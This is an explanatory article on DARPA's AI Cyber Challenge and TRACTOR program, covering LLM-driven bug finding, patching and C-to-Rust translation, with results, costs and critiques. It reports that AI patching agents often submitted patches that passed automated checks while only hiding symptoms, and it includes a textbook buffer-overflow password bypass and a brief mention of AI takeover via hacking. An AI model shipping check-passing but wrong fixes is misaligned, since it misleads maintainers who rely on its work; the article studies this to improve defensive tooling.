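# DARPA's TRACTOR and AI Cyber Challenge as defensive uses of AI

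## The two DARPA programs and the idea of favoring defensive technology

TRACTOR and the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) use AI to make existing software harder to attack. Both are run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military. AIxCC was a prize competition that ran from 2023 to 2025. Its entrants built cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find and patch software flaws without human help. TRACTOR, short for Translating All C to Rust, is a research program that began in June 2025. It pays teams to build tools that translate old code from the programming language C into Rust, a newer language that prevents most memory errors.

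Since the early 2000s, some philosophers and technologists have argued that society should speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. They call this differential technological development. Software security looks like a natural place to try it, since patching and translation both harden code.

### Memory errors and Rust's guarantee

A running program keeps its data in memory, which is in effect one long row of numbered bytes. C lets a programmer write almost anywhere in the program's share of that row, and nothing in the language checks that the spot belongs to the variable the programmer had in mind. Dan Wallach, in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, the slides of a keynote by TRACTOR's program manager, shows the danger with a password check. Trimmed a little, it looks like this:

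```c
char buffer[8];
int ok = 0;
strcpy(buffer, input);
if (strcmp(buffer, "s3cr8tpw") == 0) ok = 1;
if (ok) printf("Welcome!\n");
```

The program sets aside an eight-byte buffer for whatever the user types, and a flag, `ok`, that starts at zero. `strcpy` copies the entire input into the buffer, however long it is. Suppose the flag sits directly after the buffer in memory and a user types twelve letter A's. The first eight fill the buffer and the other four overwrite the flag. The comparison with the real password fails, so the command that sets the flag to 1 never runs. But the flag is no longer zero, and C treats any nonzero number as true, so the program prints its welcome to someone who does not know the password.

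Even entering the correct password makes the program write one byte too many, because the password has eight characters and C adds a zero byte to the end of every string. The extra zero overwrites a flag that is already zero, so nobody notices, which is roughly how such errors survive in old code for decades.

Whether the attack works depends on where the compiler, the tool that turns source code into something a machine can run, placed the flag in memory. Writing past the end of a buffer is undefined behavior, which means the C standard doesn't require any particular result. The program may crash, keep running, or give the attacker access. Other memory errors occur when a program frees a piece of memory but keeps using it after other data has been stored there. Wallach attributes roughly 70% of the reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Google Chrome and Microsoft Windows to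 memory errors.

Memory safety is the guarantee that a program cannot read or write memory it should not. Rust provides it through rules that the compiler enforces. A line-by-line copy of the C example will not compile as ordinary Rust, which does not allow writing through a bare memory address as `strcpy` does. The programmer has to use strings and arrays that carry their own length. If a program tries to access the twelfth item of an eight-item array, either the compiler catches the mistake or a compiler-inserted check halts the program, so the neighboring variable is unchanged. To prevent errors of timing, the compiler tracks which part of the program owns each piece of memory and which other parts are borrowing it. It rejects any program in which a borrower could outlast the memory it borrows.

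In Wallach's slides, Google's Gemini model translates the password check into safe Rust. The new version has no fixed buffer or flag and just compares two strings. Memory safety prevents the overflow, but it doesn't fix the bad idea of keeping the secret password in the source code, where anyone can still read it.

Rust's memory-safety guarantee does not cover unsafe Rust, which is code marked "unsafe" where the compiler permits operations it cannot check for memory safety. Safe Rust can still crash. Wallach traces a Cloudflare outage in November 2025 to a Rust program that tried to use a missing value. He also says that no choice of language would have stopped attacks such as Meltdown and Spectre, which exploit timing quirks in the processor.

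### From the Cyber Grand Challenge to TRACTOR

DARPA had tried to automate software defense once before, in the Cyber Grand Challenge. According to DARPA's *CGC* page, the competition started with more than 100 teams and ended in Las Vegas on August 4, 2016, with a hacking tournament in which seven teams' machines competed and no human was allowed to intervene. For nearly twelve hours, each machine searched for flaws in custom-written software that nobody had analyzed before, patched its own copies, and probed its opponents' copies for unpatched flaws. The top prize was $2 million.

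The winning machine, Mayhem, then entered the human tournament at DEF CON, a large annual hacker conference. It came last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points to the winners' 113,555, according to slides from the 2017 security summer school ISSISP. The team in 14th place finished less than 2% ahead of it. According to the same slides, the machines patched famous flaws such as Heartbleed in under five minutes but missed many others. Mike Walker, the manager who had launched the challenge in 2013, predicted in the press release on the result (DARPA, 2016) that the work would hasten the day when attackers lose their "inherent advantage".

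The next attempt came seven years later. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of AIxCC whose authors include the leader of the winning team, calls the competition the "spiritual successor" of the Cyber Grand Challenge, which it dates to 2014–2016. It identifies two differences. The 2016 machines worked on compiled programs for a special-purpose operating system, while AIxCC's entrants had to find and repair flaws in the source code of real open-source projects written in C and Java. AIxCC's entrants could also use large language models, which nobody had in 2016.

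DARPA opened AIxCC at the Black Hat security conference on August 9, 2023 (DARPA, 2023). It offered to fund up to seven small businesses, and everyone else could enter at their own expense. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to supply technology and expertise, and ARPA-H, the government's health research agency, joined in March 2024. A semifinal in August 2024 cut the field from 42 entrants to seven. In the August 2025 final, the finalists' systems found most of the flaws that the organizers had planted, and Team Atlanta won the $4 million first prize (DARPA, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, 2025).

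To collect their prize money, teams had to publish their systems as open source, as Kathleen Fisher, director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, explains in the podcast episode DARPA's *AIxCC* (2025). DARPA and ARPA-H then offered another $1.4 million, in steps of $10,000 and up to $200,000 a team, to finalists who get their systems working on critical infrastructure software. In 2026 the trade outlet Cybersecurity Dive described the contest's open-source tools as a much cheaper alternative to Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose skill at finding flaws had alarmed people.

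DARPA's Information Innovation Office runs TRACTOR through contracts. It picks teams from written proposals, holds them to deliverables and deadlines, and may cut those that fall behind. Wallach dates the idea of replacing C to December 2022, eight months before DARPA opened AIxCC, so TRACTOR is not a follow-up to AIxCC, although it launched later. By March 2023 the agency's answer was "When can you start?" DARPA announced the program in July 2024, proposals were due that November, and six teams began work in June 2025, two months before the AIxCC final. TRACTOR has no scoreboard. Instead, an outside team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory does the testing, according to DARPA's *TRACTOR* page.

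The programs most similar to TRACTOR are in formal methods, the use of mathematics to prove that software does what its specification requires. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* page lists TRACTOR as one of ten programs in that field. An earlier program, HACMS, had applied such methods to quadcopters, helicopters and cars. Of the others on the list, V-SPELLS is probably the most similar to TRACTOR. It aims to let engineers replace parts of a large old system, piece by piece, with new components that come with proofs. PROVERS tries to make proof tools usable by software engineers who have no training in them. AMP (Assured Micropatching) aims to make small, safe repairs to old programs whose source code may be lost. This is closer to the work of AIxCC, which is not on the list.

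AIxCC and TRACTOR are loosely connected, mostly through people. The formal-methods page features "Closing the Software Vulnerability Gap", a talk Fisher gave at DEF CON in August 2024. Trail of Bits (2024), the security company that later took second place in AIxCC, lists Fisher among the speakers on the AIxCC stage at that conference, quite possibly for the same talk. In the 2025 podcast, Fisher looks forward to a world where "software does what it's supposed to do and nothing else", which nearly matches the goal stated on the formal-methods page. AIxCC's manager, Andrew Carney, comes closest to joining the two lines of work. The summary of CyberScoop's interview *DARPA's Andrew Carney on AIxCC's quest for truly autonomous AI* describes DARPA's vision as a merger of formal software engineering with large language models, which would also cover TRACTOR.

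The premises of the two programs are still slightly at odds. DARPA's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities Once and For All* (2024), which announced TRACTOR, says the field has learned over two decades that relying on bug-finding tools "is not enough". AIxCC was then halfway through an expensive effort to build better ones. The two programs are compatible if patching is for the large amount of code that nobody will get around to rewriting for years.

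### Differential technological development and d/acc

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced differential technological development in *Existential Risks* (2002), a survey of the ways humanity might go extinct. Bostrom worried about nanotechnology and machine intelligence. He doubted that anyone could block a lucrative technology forever, but the order in which technologies arrive seemed to him easier to influence. He advised slowing dangerous technologies where possible and speeding up those that reduce the danger from others.

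Twenty years later, researchers at Oxford developed this into a principle for funders and regulators. Their working paper, *Differential technology development* (2022), is modeled on climate policy, where favoring low-emission technologies already reduces the harm from others. It names three kinds of technology worth advancing early. Defensive technologies limit the harm from other technologies, as a vaccine would against an engineered virus. Safety technologies make the risky technology itself less dangerous, and substitutes do the same job at lower risk, as solar power does in place of coal. The principle assumes that people can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. The paper finds only that both are "sometimes viable", but adds that the principle may still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. Sandbrink et al. (2024) later published a peer-reviewed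 version of nearly the same proposal, under a new name, in *Risk-sensitive innovation*.

Vitalik Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) makes a political case for favoring defensive technology. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, coined "d/acc" in a late 2023 essay on techno-optimism. It stands for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration, and plays on "e/acc", a movement that wants to speed up all technology. Buterin wants to speed up the technologies that help people defend themselves, without giving more power to central authorities. He connects these two goals because he thinks free societies do best where defense is easy (Switzerland is the usual example). Where defense is hard, he thinks people are more likely to fight one another and then be ruled by the strongest.

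Compared with Bostrom's version, d/acc at first included little about holding back dangerous technologies. Buterin calls this the most compelling criticism of his 2023 essay. People in AI safety argued that if superintelligent AI is only a few years away, good defenses will take too long to build, so somebody has to slow the dangerous work. Buterin responded in his 2025 essay by supporting legal liability for harm done with AI and, if that proves too weak, a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency. He regards both as temporary measures that give defensive technology more time to develop.

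Whether a technology counts as "defensive" depends on the offense-defense balance, which compares how much attackers must spend to succeed with how much defenders must spend to stop them. Because the balance is a ratio, a tool that halves what each side must spend doesn't change it. Most people think the balance in software starts out favoring attackers. In the DARPA podcast, Michael Brown of Trail of Bits gives the usual reason, which is that defenders have to cover every place all the time while an attacker needs to be right only once. Buterin's test for a d/acc technology is that it should work better for building and protecting than for destroying, though he admits that some technologies serve both purposes.

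Cyber defense is one of the main branches of d/acc. Buterin distinguishes it from "info defense", the fight against scams and misinformation, because people can more easily agree on who the attacker is, and in a break-in this is usually clear. An AI trying to take over the world might hack computers, release a plague, or persuade people to do things, and Buterin sees secure software as the defense against hacking. To encourage it, Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to do catastrophic harm, which would give nearly everyone who runs a computer system a reason to secure it.

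Buterin thinks much better security is within reach through secure hardware, sandboxing (confining a program so that a break-in cannot spread) and formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof about what a program does. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* quotes a post from May 2026, when AI models were finding flaws at a rate that worried many programmers. In it, Buterin disputes the claim that AI bug-finding will make secure code impossible. Buterin is "much more optimistic", largely because AI can also help write the proofs. Buterin proposes putting a small verified core at the center of a system and sandboxing the less important parts around it. In the accompanying essay, according to the crypto news outlet Bankless, Buterin also warns that a proof can miss a critical assumption or leave out the part of the real system that an attacker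 targets.

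## Finding and patching flaws: the AI Cyber Challenge

Patching is useful because hospitals, banks and power companies already run software that nobody is about to replace. Much of it is open source, and volunteers maintain a good deal of it. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, calls it "ancient digital scaffolding" and a problem "beyond human scale" in the agency's podcast. In DARPA's announcement of the AIxCC results, he says the usual way of finding and fixing flaws is slow, too expensive and reliant on a small workforce, while attackers are using AI to do more. A patch fixes the existing software, may change only a single line, and reaches users with the next update.

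Andrew Carney, AIxCC's manager, has spent most of a 20-year career looking for vulnerabilities but thinks the main shortage is of fixes. Carney says in the podcast that finding flaws matters, but patching "is where we really change the game". In an interview with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body that advised the contest, Carney said DARPA did not want to build systems that made open-source maintainers' work harder.

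That worry was reasonable. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the curl project, whose code transfers data for a huge range of devices and websites, closed its bug bounty after AI-written reports swamped its reviewers. The maintainers of the video software FFmpeg complained that Google reported real bugs without supplying fixes.

### How a cyber reasoning system works

AIxCC took its target programs from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests more than 1,000 open-source projects by fuzzing. Fuzzing runs a program on many generated inputs to find ones that make it fail. Each project comes with harnesses, small programs that feed an input to one part of the software. OSS-Fuzz also builds the software with sanitizers, extra checks that stop the program at errors that might not otherwise crash it, such as a write past the end of a buffer.

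A fuzzer changes inputs more or less at random and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. It is less effective when a program accepts only input in a specific format, such as a well-formed spreadsheet. A language model can read the source code and work out what input the program accepts. In six of the seven finalists' systems, models supplied the fuzzer with promising inputs, usually by writing short scripts to generate them. Five systems also used models to look for flaws directly, by building an input meant to trigger a particular flaw. Even an input that failed to trigger the flaw could give the fuzzer a better starting point.

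An input that triggers the flaw is called a proof of vulnerability. A crash that anyone can reproduce is stronger evidence than a model's assessment that some code looks dangerous, which may be wrong. The system then passes the crash report to a patching agent, a language model that can search the code and test changes. The system rebuilds the program with the agent's patch, reruns the input to check that it no longer triggers the flaw, and usually runs the project's own tests in case the patch broke something else. If a check fails, the agent receives the error and tries again.

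Team Atlanta, the winner, built its system, Atlantis, as an ensemble. Several independent bug finders shared their inputs, and eight patching agents of different designs worked on the repairs. Atlantis took the first patch that passed its checks, so if one agent failed to fix a flaw, another might still succeed. This took a lot of hardware, and *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to give roughly 1,500 processor cores to each search of a whole codebase.

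Trail of Bits' engineers broke the job into fixed steps, used models only where older tools fell short, and avoided the most expensive reasoning models. Their system, Buttercup, used four agents in sequence to diagnose each flaw's cause, choose a strategy, write the patch and review failures. According to Trail of Bits (2025), Buttercup spent more on language models ($21,100) than on ordinary computing ($18,500), so older tools must have fallen short fairly often. Atlantis spent $29,400 on language models and $73,900 on ordinary computing.

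### How the organizers scored the final

The organizers tried to base rewards on how much work a submission would save a developer. A proof earned 1 to 2 points and a patch 3 to 6, according to Zhang and colleagues. A team could earn up to another point by judging whether a warning from a static analyzer, a tool that inspects code without running it, was correct. It could also earn up to 7 points by bundling the proof, patch and warning for the same flaw, but could lose as many for a wrong match. Submissions other than bundles lost value over time, falling to half by the deadline, 6 or 12 hours after the challenge began.

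The organizers then multiplied each challenge's total by a factor that depended on the team's accuracy:

score = accuracy factor × (proofs + patches + judgments + bundles)

A team with 90% of its submissions correct lost almost none of its points. At 50% accuracy it lost 6%, and at 40% it lost 13%. These figures fit a penalty equal to the share of wrong submissions raised to the fourth power (0.5⁴ is about 0.06 and 0.6⁴ about 0.13), so a team could submit many wrong answers before losing much of its score. Only 44% of Theori's submissions were correct, and it lost 16.3 points to the penalty. It finished 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits, so without the penalty it would have come second, which paid $1.5 million more than third.

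In the semifinal, a team had to provide its own proof of a flaw before it could score points for patching it. For the final, the organizers tested every patch against all the teams' proofs, and people also reviewed the patches.

### Results of the final

The scored round began on June 26, 2025, and DARPA announced the winners in August. Seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 53 challenges, 48 of which counted. Each team could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. The organizers had planted 63 synthetic vulnerabilities in copies of real software. Together the systems found 54 and patched 43, taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch.

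The teams patched 43 flaws, which is 68% of the 63 planted and 80% of the 54 they found. DARPA wrongly describes this as patching "68% of the vulnerabilities identified", up from 25% in the semifinal. The semifinal figure was also a share of all the planted flaws, 15 of 59, according to the award slides (Carney, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*). The semifinalists patched 68% of the 22 flaws they found, so most of the improvement in a year came from finding more flaws.

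The totals also combine the results of seven systems, and nobody outside the contest would normally run all seven. Kim and colleagues credit Atlantis with finding 43 flaws. Buttercup found 28 and patched 19.

DARPA's best-known figure is the average cost of about $152 per task. The slides define a task as any successful proof, patch, judgment or bundle, so $152 is not the cost of repairing a flaw, and it may understate the cost of a useful submission. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which implies about 2,360 successful tasks at $152 each, but Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions, right or wrong, after removing duplicates. The $152 figure therefore probably includes many duplicates. Lacrosse's system alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Dividing the total by the 43 patched flaws gives roughly $8,300 each. That still looks cheap compared with the larger bug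 bounties, which DARPA says can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars, but it excludes the $2 million that each finalist received to develop its system.

The systems also found zero-days, real flaws that the software's maintainers did not yet know about. DARPA counted 18 zero-days and 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 and 12. Neither explains the difference, but later checking probably accounts for most of it, since the slides mark the early count as pending the end of disclosure to maintainers.

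A third count comes from Woeste's *Hack to the Future*, which reports that the security firm Ada Logics reproduced 27 issues from the final. Some turned out not to be security problems. The Apache POI project, for example, warns users of its document library to expect any type of exception when processing a file, so it doesn't consider an input that causes one a vulnerability. OSS-Fuzz had already found another of the 27. The total therefore depends partly on whether the people counting include cases like these.

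The planted flaws varied in realism. Carney calls them realistic, but curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, was less impressed with one planted in curl. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), Stenberg says the organizers added support for an invented protocol, misspelled "totallyfineprotocl", and hid a "rather crude" error inside it. One big advantage of inventing flaws was that the answers could not have been in any model's training data.

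To measure how hard the final was, Zhang and colleagues ran plain fuzzing, with no language model, on the same flaws. It found 34 of the 63, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where programs tend to have stricter input requirements. Six of the finalists' systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing missed, which is decent evidence that the models added something. The models helped most when they had a hint. Of the 22 flaws that only the finalists found, 15 were in challenges where the system received a recent code change and had to find what it had broken.

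Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points to Trail of Bits' 219.4, but Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to whether their systems kept running, which makes the final ranking a less reliable guide to who had the best methods. Trail of Bits and Theori were competitive early, then almost stopped scoring after the third and fourth of seven phases. The most likely cause is a challenge based on the network analyzer Wireshark, which needed about a terabyte of disk space. 42-b3yond-6ug found nearly as many flaws as Team Atlanta but lost most of its patch points because of a bug in the code that submitted its patches. Even Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, failed without any warning on every Apache POI challenge.

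By the study's estimate, a system that reliably did only fuzzing and basic patching would have finished in the top three. Many of the people who wrote the study belong to Team Atlanta, which won the competition, so they had little reason to play down the winner's techniques.

### Wrong patches that pass the tests

A patch can stop the crash, pass every test and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues measured how often this happens with two fairly simple agents, Claude Code (Anthropic's coding tool) and MultiRetrieval (one of the eight patchers inside Atlantis). They gave both agents a working proof of each of the 63 flaws, then had experts read the patches that passed the automatic checks. Of Claude Code's 53 passing patches, 20 (38%) were wrong, as were 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%).

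Some of these patches only hid the symptom. An agent might fix an infinite loop by capping the number of iterations, leaving the cause in place. One patch to an image library prevented the crash but produced the wrong colors along edges, which the project's tests did not check. Another patch introduced a memory leak.

The more careful finalists did better. About 16% of Team Atlanta's submitted patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong. Shellphish, an academic team, got all 11 of its patches right, perhaps because it fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting. But 68% of Theori's patches were wrong, as were 77% of those from the team called All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, mostly because of bursts of bad patches on one or two challenges. Comparing the finalists with the simple agents is a bit unfair to the agents, which had to attempt all 63 flaws while the finalists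 could choose what to submit.

Better models had not solved the problem by early 2026. In *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, Team Atlanta tried ten combinations of coding agent and model, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, on the final's 63 flaws and read all 630 patches by hand. The team counted a patch as wrong if it stopped the crash but added a new bug or unexpectedly changed what the program did. Between 20% and 40% of the patches were wrong, according to Jeff Diecks's *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*.

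*PatchBench* (Shen, Li, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in September. Judging patches only by whether the crash goes away inflated agents' success rates by a factor of 1.83 on average. At that rate, an agent that seems to have fixed 55 flaws has fixed about 30. The paper also found that agents often reproduced the developers' own patches from memory, which the AIxCC finalists could not do for newly planted flaws.

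Team Atlanta's remedy is to run several agents and pick the patch most likely to be right. Diecks says this does at least as well as the best single agent, but he still wants a person to check the result. In comments accompanying 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*, Anthropic similarly advises testing patches by running them and leaving the final review to experts. The need for expert review weakens the case for patching at machine speed, because a faster model doesn't reduce the time an expert needs to read a patch.

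### What became of the systems

Four of the seven teams released their systems as open source on the day of the awards, and the other three released theirs later. More than half a year later, Chin and colleagues found that the systems were still "largely unusable" outside the teams that built them. The systems depended on a cloud setup that the organizers had shut down after the final. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 terabytes of storage. A few teams had made simpler versions, including a version of Buttercup that runs on a laptop.

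Chin and colleagues, most of them connected with Team Atlanta, built OSS-CRS to fix this. It is a common platform that runs different teams' tools on one machine, lets them exchange inputs and patches, and stops each tool when it reaches its spending limit. Moving each of Atlantis's main bug finders onto it took between one and a little over four days of work. In a trial on eight projects, with a day of computing and $50 of model use for each run, the ported system found ten previously unknown bugs. When the paper came out in March 2026, maintainers had fixed three and had not yet replied about six.

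OSS-CRS has since moved to OpenSSF, and the later results are better. Woeste reports that Team Atlanta has used it to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, and that maintainers have fixed nine of these vulnerabilities. FuzzingBrain, the system from All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, has found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which 36 have been fixed. Carney says some teams suggested patches nearly identical to the ones maintainers eventually adopted.

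Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA had paid out $830,000 of the $1.4 million in integration prizes by the time the offer ended in March 2026, and that the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite.

Maintainers' main complaint is still that they receive too many reports. In a pilot separate from AIxCC, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects. Wolf and Cochran (2026) titled their account of the pilot *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, which is close to Carney's view.

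Critical infrastructure operators, the users DARPA most wanted to reach, have been slow to adopt the tools. Theori now sells its system under the name Xint, but Tyler Nighswander, a researcher there, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" such operators. Some did not see how the tools would work on their equipment, others thought their own security staff were enough, and some were interested but could not get permission. Trail of Bits has had more success with medical devices, and its project with the US health department has fixed many flaws. It had to build a new system for that project because the devices' software usually comes as compiled code without the source code.

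## Removing memory errors at the source: TRACTOR

AIxCC's systems repaired flaws one at a time and left the rest of each program in C, where the next change could introduce the same kind of error. TRACTOR aims to remove memory errors as a class by replacing the C code. Wallach's slide "We've tried everything!" lists twelve other defenses, including developer training, fuzzing and sandboxing. He puts memory errors at roughly 70% of reported flaws, a figure from a 2023 Microsoft talk that suggests how far those defenses fall short. Some new chips, including those in recent iPhones, can stop a program that writes into the wrong block of memory, but they don't protect the computers people already own.

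Safe Rust would remove this whole class of errors, but rewriting code is expensive. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion to rewrite one billion lines, or $1,000 a line. Google has spent several years rewriting sensitive parts of Android in Rust and now sees far fewer memory errors there, though still some. Few open-source projects could pay for such a rewrite. If only some code can be replaced, Wallach would start with parsers, the parts of a program that read files and messages from outside. He says hand-written parsers are arguably the source of 80% of published flaws in C and C++ programs.

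### Why a literal translation gains little

C2Rust, a tool from the companies Immunant and Galois, translates C into Rust using fixed rules, without AI. Its output usually behaves like the original program because it copies the original's methods. Wallach gives the example of a program that greets the user by name. The C version reads the name with `argv[1]`, which C2Rust translates as `*argv.offset(1 as libc::c_int as isize)`. This is the same unchecked memory access, so it has to go in unsafe Rust, where the compiler can't guarantee memory safety. Both the C program and its C2Rust translation can crash if the user gives no name. Wallach's handwritten Rust version is a few lines long and treats a missing name as empty.

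Farrukh, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*, ran C2Rust on 24 C programs. In the 15 translations that compiled, an average of 69.6% of the lines were unsafe. Making such code safe requires working out which part of the program owns each piece of memory and which parts may change it. C programmers keep that information in their heads or in comments, but in Rust it has to be in the code.

TRACTOR therefore aims for Rust that not only runs but, according to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*, is as good as a skilled Rust developer's.

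### How the teams combine models with program analysis

The six teams' methods range from mostly machine learning to mostly programming-language theory. ForCLift, a $5 million project led by Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is near the theory end. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) describes its method, verified lifting. Language models and program analysis produce a Rust version of a piece of C, and formal tools then try to prove that the two versions behave alike. The proofs require mathematical models of what programs in each language mean, and the team works piece by piece to keep the proofs manageable. Alvin Cheung, one of the project's leaders, says verified lifting has worked in several other domains but calls translating C to Rust "a complex and unsolved problem".

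Intel's IDEAS relies on tests instead of proofs and gives the language model very little freedom. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026) explain in *IDEAS for TRACTOR* that ordinary software decides what to translate and in what order, starting with the functions and data structures that others depend on. For each one, the model receives the C code, the relevant Rust produced so far, and examples of how the rest of the program uses it. The examples matter because sometimes only the code that uses a C pointer shows what it points to.

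The compiler rejects any answer that contains unsafe code, and IDEAS prompts the model again. A thin wrapper, where unsafe code is allowed, then connects the new Rust to the remaining C. The tests can therefore run on the half-translated program before the next step, which catches a badly translated data structure before hundreds of functions depend on it. Once everything is in Rust, the wrappers can be removed.

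Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a design somewhere between these two. CRISP rewrites the code in small steps, using language models for some and symbolic analysis for others. A separate tool, CLEAR, checks that the C and the Rust behave the same way.

ACTOR adds little to an off-the-shelf coding agent. In *Agentic C to Rust translation*, Schesch and Ernst (2026) give the agent a prompt of at most 536 words and let it choose its own strategy. A second prompt tells the agent to write tests that compare the Rust with the original C, and to fix any differences. DARPA funds all four of these projects.

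### How MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the translations

*TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes the program's tests as of September 2026. The laboratory cares most about correctness, which it tests by running the C and the Rust on the same inputs and requiring the same output, error messages and exit code. To measure safety, it uses a modified compiler to count the operations that actually require unsafe Rust, but the count doesn't show whether the translator could have avoided them. For example, one team's tool wrote a safe function and then an unsafe wrapper that repeated all of the function's work instead of calling it.

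Style matters because people will have to maintain the translated code. Automatic checks flag clumsy Rust, and human reviewers score the code from 1 to 5 on six aspects, partly because a translator can switch off the automatic warnings. The laboratory also measures how fast the translated program runs and how long the translation takes.

Teams receive the public test cases six months before an evaluation but don't see the hidden ones. The first set, Battery 01, consists mostly of C that fits Rust's rules fairly easily. Battery 02 adds memory that the program requests as it runs and data that several parts of the program can change. It also includes a few entries from the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers compete to hide what their code does. There are also three larger projects. The biggest, at about 100,000 lines, is a modified version of libgit2, a library that provides the functions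 of the version-control program Git.

A translation can pass its tests and still be wrong on inputs they don't cover, and Okhravi and colleagues do not claim that a translation that passes is equivalent to the C code. Tests cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years.

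Undefined behavior poses a different problem, because there is no right answer to match. If twelve letter A's get an attacker past the C password check, it is unclear whether a faithful translation should let the attacker in too. The laboratory's general rule is that C code means whatever it does when compiled with Clang on the test machine. That would suggest yes, but the laboratory leaves inputs known to trigger undefined behavior out of the automatic score and looks at them separately. It considers a silent change in behavior the most dangerous choice, since the developers might never notice it. It thinks keeping the old behavior or stopping with an error is better, but hasn't settled on a best answer.

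### Results from the teams and from outside TRACTOR

By April 2026 the laboratory had evaluated all six teams on Battery 01. According to Farrukh and colleagues, the teams passed 82.2% of the cases on average, with results ranging from 48.0% to 98.7%. In August, Intel reported that IDEAS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed every test on 73 of Battery 02's 80 projects, or 75 if it could use test results while translating. With GPT-5.4, it passed every test on 63 projects without test results and 70 with them.

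ACTOR's best version passed 325 of 338 cases from both batteries and two of the larger projects, at a total cost of $93. C2Rust passed 204. However, 128 of the cases are different builds of one program, the digital-signature software SPHINCS+, and C2Rust failed all of them because of one pair of conflicting declarations. On the other 210 cases, C2Rust passed 204 and ACTOR passed 197, so the old tool was slightly better at reproducing what small programs do.

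Half of ACTOR's code was still unsafe, compared with 70% of C2Rust's. Schesch and Ernst mostly blame the benchmark, which requires translated libraries to work as drop-in replacements for the C. They are probably right, since only 1% of ACTOR's code was unsafe on a benchmark without that requirement.

Large programs are much harder to translate. When DARPA's team tried six translators on libgit2, only ACTOR's output was "even close to correct", according to a verdict quoted by Schesch and Ernst. In Intel's own experiment, Arvinte and Cornelius translated libgit2's command-line program, about 112,000 lines of C, and deliberately withheld the project's tests. The translation cost about $2,500, or two cents a line. It compiled and contained no unsafe code. The help command worked, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately.

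One cause was that the code compared two items' memory addresses instead of their contents. The model had also left some file operations as empty stubs, which compile without errors. Fixing these problems took eight hours of human work and another $6.50 of AI use. After that, the project's benchmark script ran without crashing, and `git blame` gave exactly the right output on Git's own code. The repair took little time and money, but the other commands weren't checked as strictly.

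Researchers outside TRACTOR have had similar results. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) describes Reboot, a system built by researchers at Amazon and the National University of Singapore who acknowledge no DARPA funding. An interpreter runs programs written in another language, such as JavaScript, and often has to handle code from strangers. Reboot strips an interpreter down to a version that can do little more than print a greeting, translates that version, and then restores one or a few features at a time, running tests at every stage.

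Reboot translated six interpreters of 6,000 to 23,000 lines into entirely safe Rust, for $460 to $1,780 each. People stepped in between 1 and 11 times per program, for about five minutes each time. All six translations passed every test Reboot had been given, but only 62–92% of the tests Wang and colleagues had withheld. Total running time on the supplied tests rose by 16% to 162%.

For a security test, 20 old flaws were put back into mujs, a JavaScript interpreter, before it was translated. The translation eliminated 14 and made four less harmful. The remaining two still let an attacker crash the interpreter by making it run out of stack space, but no memory corruption remained. The result may slightly overstate how well the method works, because the model could have memorized the published fixes.

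Google has replaced giflib, a C library for GIF images that it depends on, with a Rust version. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that Google's security team used AI to translate the code and tested the result with differential fuzzing, which runs the old and new versions on the same generated inputs and looks for differences. The Rust version stayed compatible and kept the original's speed, though the AI still needed human oversight.

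### Defects that the translators' own checks missed

*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, November 2026) surveyed 34 translators that use language models. Eleven had released both the C and the Rust in runnable form, and all eleven releases included faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects, 93 of which produced wrong output or a crash on ordinary inputs. He counted only cases where he found no undefined behavior in the C, so the defects can't be attributed to the original code.

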